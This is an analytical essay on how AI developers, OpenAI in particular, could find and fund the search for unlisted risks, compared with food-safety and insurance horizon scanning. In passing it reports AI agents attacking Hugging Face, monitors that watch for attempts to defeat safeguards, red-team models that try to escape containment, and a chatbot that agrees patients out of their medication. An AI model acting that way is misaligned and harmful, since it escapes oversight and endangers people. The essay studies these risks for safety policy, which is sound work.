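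The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new document "clearly better" than the old one because it explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, although the post also considers it totally inadequate overall. Someone who shares that view of the structure could also defend deleting the search, which had no thresholds, budget or stated method and so didn't fit a policy built on measurement. If staff were neglecting the search, deleting it made the framework more accurate without reducing safety.

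The contest shows that staff didn't completely neglect OpenAI's promise of a continual process, but one contest falls far short of it. Even a neglected promise has some value, because employees and outsiders can ask what the company has done about it. If the promise was too vague to follow, OpenAI could have kept it and added a budget and a method.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

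The deletion still mattered a year later. When OpenAI (2026) published its separate legal framework in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Axios reported that by 18 August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards that the company wants its revised framework to combine. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security limits what a model can reach. OpenAI accepts that it needs a broader approach than the existing framework and intends to involve outside organisations. The announcement doesn't mention a search for unknown categories of risk.

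The new monitoring could do some of that work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

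Under that last rule, the activity stops unless somebody can explain it, so a warning like the one in May 2026 would depend less on reaching the right leader.

The investigators still have a list of behaviours to look for. If a group of agents began adopting one another's goals but did nothing forbidden, the system might not flag it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If OpenAI spent one more percentage point on picking out transcripts unlike any seen before, and paid people to read them, part of the system would search for new risks.

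OpenAI had added more controls by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also continuously attack its containment by trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that should be off limits. This is confirmatory testing of the threat that the July attack exposed. The attacking models may well find new paths through the defences, but their task doesn't call for reporting other kinds of harm.

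### Who owns a risk without a name

OpenAI may no longer have its Preparedness team, which once had the duty to search for new risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

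Those three subjects are the three tracked categories. Each has a leader, but OpenAI's statement doesn't mention one for risks outside those categories.

Dividing the work by subject has advantages. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, while specialists inside the engineering teams are closer to the models. OpenAI still had a central Preparedness team in May and June 2026, and that team didn't prevent the attack in July.

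However, the division harms discovery more than testing. A virologist can test a model equally well from a central team or a biology team. But a person who notices something outside biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement has no obvious leader to tell, and each of the three leaders can reasonably assume it's somebody else's responsibility. OpenAI could solve this without rebuilding a central team by appointing a fourth leader for everything the other three don't cover.

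### Partial equivalents elsewhere

Other organisations have parts of a discovery team. Anthropic comes closest with its pre-release audits, which can reveal behaviour that nobody has listed. The audits concentrate on what a model might do by itself, so they are less likely to reveal harms that arise from how people use it.

Google DeepMind's research led it to add harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets thresholds. But OpenAI had started tracking persuasion nearly two years earlier, so this is better evidence that a company can act on its own research than that it can discover an unfamiliar risk.

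A public institute could compare odd behaviour across several companies' models, an advantage no developer has. The UK's AISI can already run the same cyberattack simulation on models from different companies. If the nurse's finding appeared in only one company's model, the likely cause would be a fault in that company's training. If it appeared in all of them, the problem would be more general. But AISI focuses on security, and a chatbot that talks people out of taking medicine isn't a security risk in the usual sense. An institute that wanted to find such problems would need permission to investigate them even when they fall outside its main subject, or at least a duty to report them to a health regulator.

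A developer can also let outside evaluators work at its offices, but it may agree only to a narrow search, as OpenAI did with METR. In all these arrangements, the search for unlisted risks is either a by-product of other work or limited to one area.

### A fuller design

Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI have proposed making the search for new risks a regular part of risk management. A developer's own staff and outsiders would do open-ended red teaming, as specified in SaferAI's scoring criterion, and the developer would use their findings in its threat models.

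Suppose the company with the two teams adopts this design. The nurse and her colleagues use a new model for several weeks, as does an outside group with similar access. When the nurse reports the conversations about medicine, somebody writes a threat model in which a patient who doubts a prescription has a long conversation with the AI, the AI agrees more and more, and the patient decides to stop treatment. There is no attacker. Testers then build simulated patients to measure how often this happens. If the problem is common enough, the company sets a threshold and runs a confirmatory test on next year's model for this harm, which wasn't on this year's list.

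OpenAI's 2023 framework gave findings a clear route to the board but stated no time or method for the people expected to produce them. SaferAI's scoring criterion places its requirements on the search itself, where OpenAI's plan was weakest. A company would need both provisions for the search and a route to decision-makers, because a well-funded team without that route could end up like the testers OpenAI overruled in April 2025.

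Past cases give some support to using both insiders and outsiders. Only OpenAI's staff could have read its agents' messages before the attack, and outside researchers discovered emergent misalignment. Outsiders are also less likely to have based their idea of what is important on the company's list.

Reasonable evidence supports the separate parts of the design. Most teams in Anthropic's auditing game found the hidden fault, and open-ended use revealed at least a hint of trouble with the flattering update. But these examples don't show that a permanent team would prevent more harm than the same people could by improving tests for listed threats.

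A developer could compare the two approaches directly. It might give ten testers the same model for two weeks, assigning five at random to work from a list of known risks and five to explore freely. A separate group would then check every reported problem without knowing which testers had found it. The result of a single comparison would depend more on the ten testers than on the methods, so the developer would have to repeat it with other testers and models. It would also have to weight the problems by severity, because the explorers could otherwise score higher by reporting many trivial ones.

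### What would count as failure

A company could satisfy SaferAI's criterion with a team that never finds anything useful, because the criterion is based on the company's commitments. The company should therefore decide in advance what results would lead it to change or close the team.

Planted faults can reveal a weak search fairly quickly. If the team found only 2 of 20, its estimated search power would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Even allowing for bad luck, the company would have good reason to change the team's methods or mix of skills.

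It would also be a bad sign if the public repeatedly found problems before the team did. Suppose users and journalists report six serious faults in a year, all present in models the team had searched, and the team had found none of them. A team with a 40% chance of catching each fault independently would miss all six less than 5% of the time, so this team's chance of catching faults of that kind was probably lower than 40%.

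A discovery team may fail because the company doesn't act on its findings. If others confirm the findings but the company doesn't change any threat model, test or safeguard, more searching won't help. The company should record what it did about each finding, so that it can tell whether the team found nothing or managers failed to act.

A long period without a discovery is hard to interpret. If a team finds one important new risk a year on average, and the discoveries arrive independently, it has a 37% chance of finding none in any given year but only a 5% chance of finding none in three years. Closing the team after one empty year is therefore premature, but after three the estimate of one discovery a year begins to look too high.

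The manager's next step then depends on how many of the planted faults the team has found. If it has found few, it needs different people or methods. If it has found most but discovered no new risk in three years, there may be few new risks of the kinds it can detect, and the company could reasonably move some of the searchers to testing.

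## Horizon-scanning units in other fields and protected budgets

Discovery teams at AI developers are too new to show what a long search produces, but food regulators and insurers have run comparable units for well over a decade. These units regularly collect and sift early signs of new risks, work they call horizon scanning. The most detailed public record comes from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food and animal feed.

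### From a signal to a decision on food

Since 2002, EU law has required the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to look for emerging risks. *Emerging risks identification on food and feed* (Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a risk can come from a newly identified hazard or from unexpected exposure to a known one.

In 2010 EFSA set up a network of experts from national food authorities. The network met 12 times in its first five years and discussed 63 signals, 39 from EFSA and 24 from member countries, according to *Risk identification in food safety* (2017). A second group brings in outside organisations. A signal now goes through four steps:

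1. Someone proposes a topic, and EFSA decides whether to analyse it in depth.
2. If the topic seems relevant, an expert writes a briefing note on a standard form. It covers how new the issue is, how sound the evidence is, how soon harm could occur, and how widespread and severe it could be.
3. The networks discuss the note. They classify the issue as an emerging risk, as not an emerging risk, or as needing more information.
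4. EFSA checks whether the issue is within its remit and whether anyone is already studying it, then decides on any follow-up.

According to Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues (2026) in *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities*, EFSA considered 55 topics in 2025, analysed 43 in depth and wrote briefing notes on 25. The networks accepted four of these 25 as emerging risks, rejected four and wanted more information on the other 17.

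The table compares this with earlier years. The figures come from EFSA (2023) for 2020, Food Safety Magazine's *Emerging food safety risks in Europe* for 2021, EFSA (2024) for 2023, and EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* for 2024.

| Year | Topics considered | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| 2021 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 2023 | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| 2024 | 65 | 7 | 11% |
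| 2025 | 55 | 4 | 7% |

The 2020 figure isn't quite comparable, because the network accepted those six topics only as "emerging issues", a looser status. From 2021 to 2025 the number of topics tripled, but the number accepted fell from eight to four. EFSA may have started counting weaker topics, or the experts may already have been proposing the strongest ones when the list was short. Either way, a unit shouldn't expect its discoveries to increase in proportion to the signals it collects.

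All four risks accepted in 2025 were known hazards to which people or animals had new or greater exposure. One was bongkrekic acid, a bacterial toxin involved in a fatal poisoning from home-fermented corn in North America. The networks recommended public warnings, training for doctors and monitoring for cases in Europe. Toxicologists already knew the toxin was dangerous, so one foreign case was enough to justify these fairly cheap steps. Another was Cafodos, a mixture that makes spoiled fish look fresh. EFSA alerted the EU's Food Fraud Network to it.

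### Searching without waiting for a tip

EFSA has also tried more systematic searches. *Emerging chemical risks in food and feed* (2024) describes one that started with about 15,000 industrial chemicals. Researchers narrowed these to the 2,336 their models could handle, then chose 212 priorities based on how much of each chemical reaches the environment, whether it breaks down, whether it builds up in food and how toxic it is. They measured 12 of the 212 precisely in 15 foods, including kale, salmon and eggs, and recommended further study of three of the chemicals.

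The other 200 chemicals dropped out mainly for practical reasons. Some reacted with the usual solvents or wouldn't dissolve in them, and for others nobody sold a reference sample. The researchers hadn't shown that any of these were safe. OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable can likewise exclude risks that nobody has ruled out, so a register of AI risks should distinguish those that a company has tested and dismissed from those it couldn't test.

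The researchers also ran a non-target screen, which looks for substances that nobody has specified in advance. They measured three more compounds as a result, but detected none of them.

Reading the literature produced even less. For 15 known chemicals, EFSA retrieved 1,363 scientific articles from 2020, and after two rounds of screening only four seemed worth taking to the network. An expert needed about three hours to screen 150 references. Assuming every reviewer read everything at their stage, each useful article took about 16 hours of expert time. A search on newly identified chemicals found 22 useful articles out of 831, nine times the rate. This gives some support for looking beyond known chemicals, although one would expect fewer surprises about a substance as well studied as paracetamol.

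An AI developer could use a model to do the first round of reading, which would make a low yield easier to accept. People would still need to check what the model discarded.

### A hit, two misses and a critical review

EFSA's most persistent follow-up concerns ciguatera, a poisoning from eating fish that contain certain algal toxins. In its first five years, the network discussed the risk to Europe. A research project followed, then a second, which began in August 2022 and was due to end in May 2026. It collected data on outbreaks, developed laboratory methods and mapped toxic fish around the Canary Islands. The early signal succeeded in prompting years of work, but there is no estimate of how many poisonings that work prevented.

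Donohoe and colleagues describe two problems that food authorities missed, the dye Sudan I in spices and the horsemeat scandal. In both cases, early intelligence existed, but the authorities couldn't tell what it meant and didn't connect information from different sources. OpenAI had a similar problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

Although Donohoe and colleagues belonged to a working group that advised EFSA, they were fairly critical of its procedure. They considered the expert networks the procedure's main strength. But in 2018 nobody was clearly responsible for follow-up, and EFSA had no system for returning to old issues and no way to estimate the harm its work avoided. It also did no open searches, or scans that don't start from a particular issue.

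Some of this has improved. In 2025 EFSA went back to a bacterium it had examined in 2024, found no new evidence and left its status unchanged. It also has a separate process for broader signals, such as new technologies and political changes. *Horizon Scanning Updates* (Bottex, 2025) describes how staff compare a signal with EFSA's current strategy, assess its relevance and consider what skills or partners they would need. EFSA's Preparedness Council then makes a decision, which can lead to a change in strategy.

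Few signals seem to get that far. Of the 14 in the 2025 report, EFSA was still studying two and had stopped work on the other 12, in 11 cases because it considered that actions were already in place. By June 2026, EFSA (2026) listed 11 signals. It considered that actions were already in place for six, was analysing four and had dropped one.

"Actions are in place" can refer to useful work. For example, after its advisers questioned whether EFSA was prepared for agricultural terrorism, it chose that as the scenario for its 2026 crisis exercises. But EFSA also closed a signal about workers' fear that AI would make them obsolete because none of its own staff had reported anxiety. That lack of reports is hard to interpret, since people who fear for their jobs may not tell their employer. A developer could similarly dismiss a new AI risk by pointing to an existing filter. It should first have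 to test whether the filter works against that risk.

### Swiss Re and Singapore

Swiss Re insures other insurers, so a risk it overlooks can lead to claims years later on contracts it has already signed. It began looking for early signs of risk in the late 1990s, according to the Geneva Association's *Making Risk Management Adaptive to a Faster, Taller, Bigger World*. Swiss Re has published findings from its system, SONAR ("systematic observation of notions associated with risk"), since 2013, according to its *From crypto Picassos to frozen anthrax* (2022).

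Swiss Re's *SONAR* defines emerging risks as new or changing risks that are difficult to quantify and could have a major impact. OpenAI, by contrast, won't make a risk a tracked category until someone can measure it.

Swiss Re's process starts with employees, who post early signals on an internal website where colleagues can discuss them. Specialists add signals from outside experts, group them into themes and judge their possible effect on the business, as the company's *Emerging risks* explains. They then study a few topics in depth, which in 2016 included earthquakes caused by human activity. Swiss Re's *Our SONAR framework* argues that all signals deserve equal attention at the start, because nobody can predict which will matter.

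Swiss Re's own example of a success is antimicrobial resistance, in which infections stop responding to drugs. *Emerging Risk Improving the top line* (Swiss Re, 2019) traces it from a SONAR entry in 2010 to an internal report in 2011 and the group's map of emerging risks from 2012 to 2017. The life and health business issued a risk update on mortality trends in 2016, about six years after the first entry, even though the company had money at stake. Swiss Re also added resistance to its influenza model. Doctors had known about resistance for decades, so Swiss Re's achievement was to connect it with its own contracts.

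Swiss Re doesn't seem to have published how many signals pass each step or which risks it missed. Its chief risk officer, Patrick Raaflaub, told readers of the 2015 report that many of its topics might never become significant but some definitely would (Insurance Journal, 2015). He was probably right, but such a prediction is almost impossible to get wrong. A developer that publishes a list of possible AI risks should give each one a probability and a date so that outsiders can check its record later.

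Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme has an even thinner public record. Its office is part of the National Security Coordination Secretariat, within the Prime Minister's Office, so it is unusually close to decision-makers. Brockmann (2013), in *Government Foresight*, interviewed its director, Lock Pin Chew, about a 2012 reorganisation that created a Think Centre, a Solutions Centre and an Experimentation Centre. There are no figures on signals or decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the office's position gave it much influence.

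### What AI developers can copy

EFSA's standard form would work well for reporting AI risks. The nurse who found the conversations about medicine could fill one in without knowing how to build a test, and managers could compare her finding with others. EFSA also publishes the topics it rejects, with a reason for each, and refers issues outside its remit to other bodies. When experts raised the Oropouche virus, which has not spread within Europe, EFSA passed it to the EU's disease control agency. An AI security institute could similarly refer the nurse's finding to a health regulator.

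These units would be too slow for AI. EFSA's network has met about twice a year. OpenAI's agents began their attack 60 days after leaving their first known note. If a committee meets every six months, there is about a one-in-three chance that a meeting falls within any given 60 days. An AI unit would need to sift possible new risks every week and have the power to call a decision at short notice. Donohoe and colleagues describe one to three years as the short term for food, but in AI that can cover several generations of models.

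Access to evidence is a bigger difference. In Singapore, investigators traced high levels of mercury on produce from an indoor farm to a coating on the LED lights, which few people would have thought to list as a hazard. But anyone can buy vegetables and test them for mercury, and a New Zealand institute brought the case to EFSA's attention. By contrast, only OpenAI could have read its agents' messages. A public horizon-scanning unit for AI would therefore need a legal right to see incident logs and samples of internal transcripts. Without that right, it could study only what released models do.

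### The Superalignment pledge

A company also has to keep funding a unit after its launch. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Superalignment was not a discovery team, but its history is good evidence of what can happen to a promised share.

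OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between reviews, but leaders routinely refused.

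The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Another said it had existed from the start. Either way, the team lost Sutskever's influence, which it had depended on heavily.

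The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total could have shrunk every year without OpenAI breaking its promise. If the total later quadrupled, 20% of the original amount would be 5% of the new total, and 5% would be 1.25%.

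OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop in their reply to Leike. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on research into future ones. There are respectable arguments for that choice, but a company that makes it should say openly that it is withdrawing the pledge.

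### Ways to protect a budget

A protected budget is money, staff or computing power that managers can't move to other work under deadline pressure. The table shows six ways to protect a discovery team's budget, and how a company could still get around each.

| Device | What it guards against | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Small cuts every quarter | Counting other work as discovery |
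| Separate computing power | Repeated refusals of requests for chips | Providing chips but not the newest model |
| Reporting line outside product teams | Control by the person who sets the release date | Appointing a head with no influence |
| Multi-year term | Closure after one empty year | Leaving vacancies unfilled |
| Guaranteed follow-up | Findings that nobody tests | Running a token test |
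| Review date | Permanent funding for a poor team | Choosing reviewers who want the money |

Having its own computing power would have helped Superalignment most directly, because the team wouldn't have needed to request each extra allocation. A fixed share would have helped only if it had been better defined, specifying the total, the period, the work that counts and who does the counting. For example, a company might promise the search for new risks at least 5% of the computing power it actually uses for research each quarter, with an outside auditor checking the figure. If OpenAI had published such accounts, the shortfall would have been visible by about October 2023, seven months before Kahn reported it.

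The 5% is only an illustration. OpenAI's 20% was for controlling future AI, with none set aside for finding unlisted risks. Under SaferAI's criterion for discovery, companies are expected to state their resources but can choose the amount. No single share would suit every organisation, since the best split depends on the size of the budget.

Guaranteed follow-up needs its own reserve. EFSA's *Piloting a process for Emerging Risks Identification* reports that the agency's 2010–2012 pilot led to four outsourced projects, including one on how climate change might affect a fungal toxin in cereals. Without money for such work, a signal is reported but not investigated. In the worked example with follow-up, about a quarter of the time spent outside the original list went to testing discoveries, which is a reasonable starting point for the reserve.

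### The case against protection

A protected budget can keep money in weak work. If a discovery team has no good ideas, its chips sit idle while the virologists wait for computing power. The company can reduce this waste by letting the team lend out its chips and reclaim them at short notice. If a review shows that the team searches badly, the company should still reserve the budget for discovery, because otherwise every manager who wants the money would benefit from the team's failure.

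Protecting the search team's budget can also delay urgent work. If a model comes close to the virology threshold a week before release, a manager may need everyone who can help. The budget rules could let the company borrow the search team's staff in an emergency if a senior leader approves it in writing and the team gets the time back within the next quarter. If the written approvals show emergencies every month, the testing budget is too small.

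Isolation is harder to fix. A team outside the product groups may hear about launches late, and its findings may reach people who never asked for them. Minutes of a June 2026 meeting of EFSA's networks list spreading these methods across a large organisation and keeping a long-term focus among the challenges (EFSA, 2026). Swiss Re deals with isolation by placing SONAR inside its risk management organisation. A developer could have its board set the discovery budget while the searchers work alongside the testers and attend release meetings. It could also require the release manager to answer each finding in writing. These steps would stop managers from ignoring the team by accident, but managers could still reject its findings for bad reasons.

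A team that will be closed unless it finds something has a reason to exaggerate. Reporting on 2017, EFSA (2019) argued that people should judge its procedure by the process, not by the number of issues it identifies. EFSA's division of roles also helps, because the expert who proposes an issue doesn't decide alone whether to accept it. But 17 of the 25 briefing notes in 2025 ended in a request for more information, so there is also a risk that committees avoid rejecting issues. The deadlines proposed earlier for a register of candidate risks would force a decision.

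None of these designs can stop a chief executive who is determined to take the money back. Staff can resign and journalists can report it, as happened with Superalignment, but by then the team may be gone. EFSA's search is more secure because EU law requires it, so its managers can't delete the duty as OpenAI deleted its own in 2025. But the law didn't specify who should act on the findings, and 16 years later Donohoe and colleagues were still asking EFSA to define its role in following them up.
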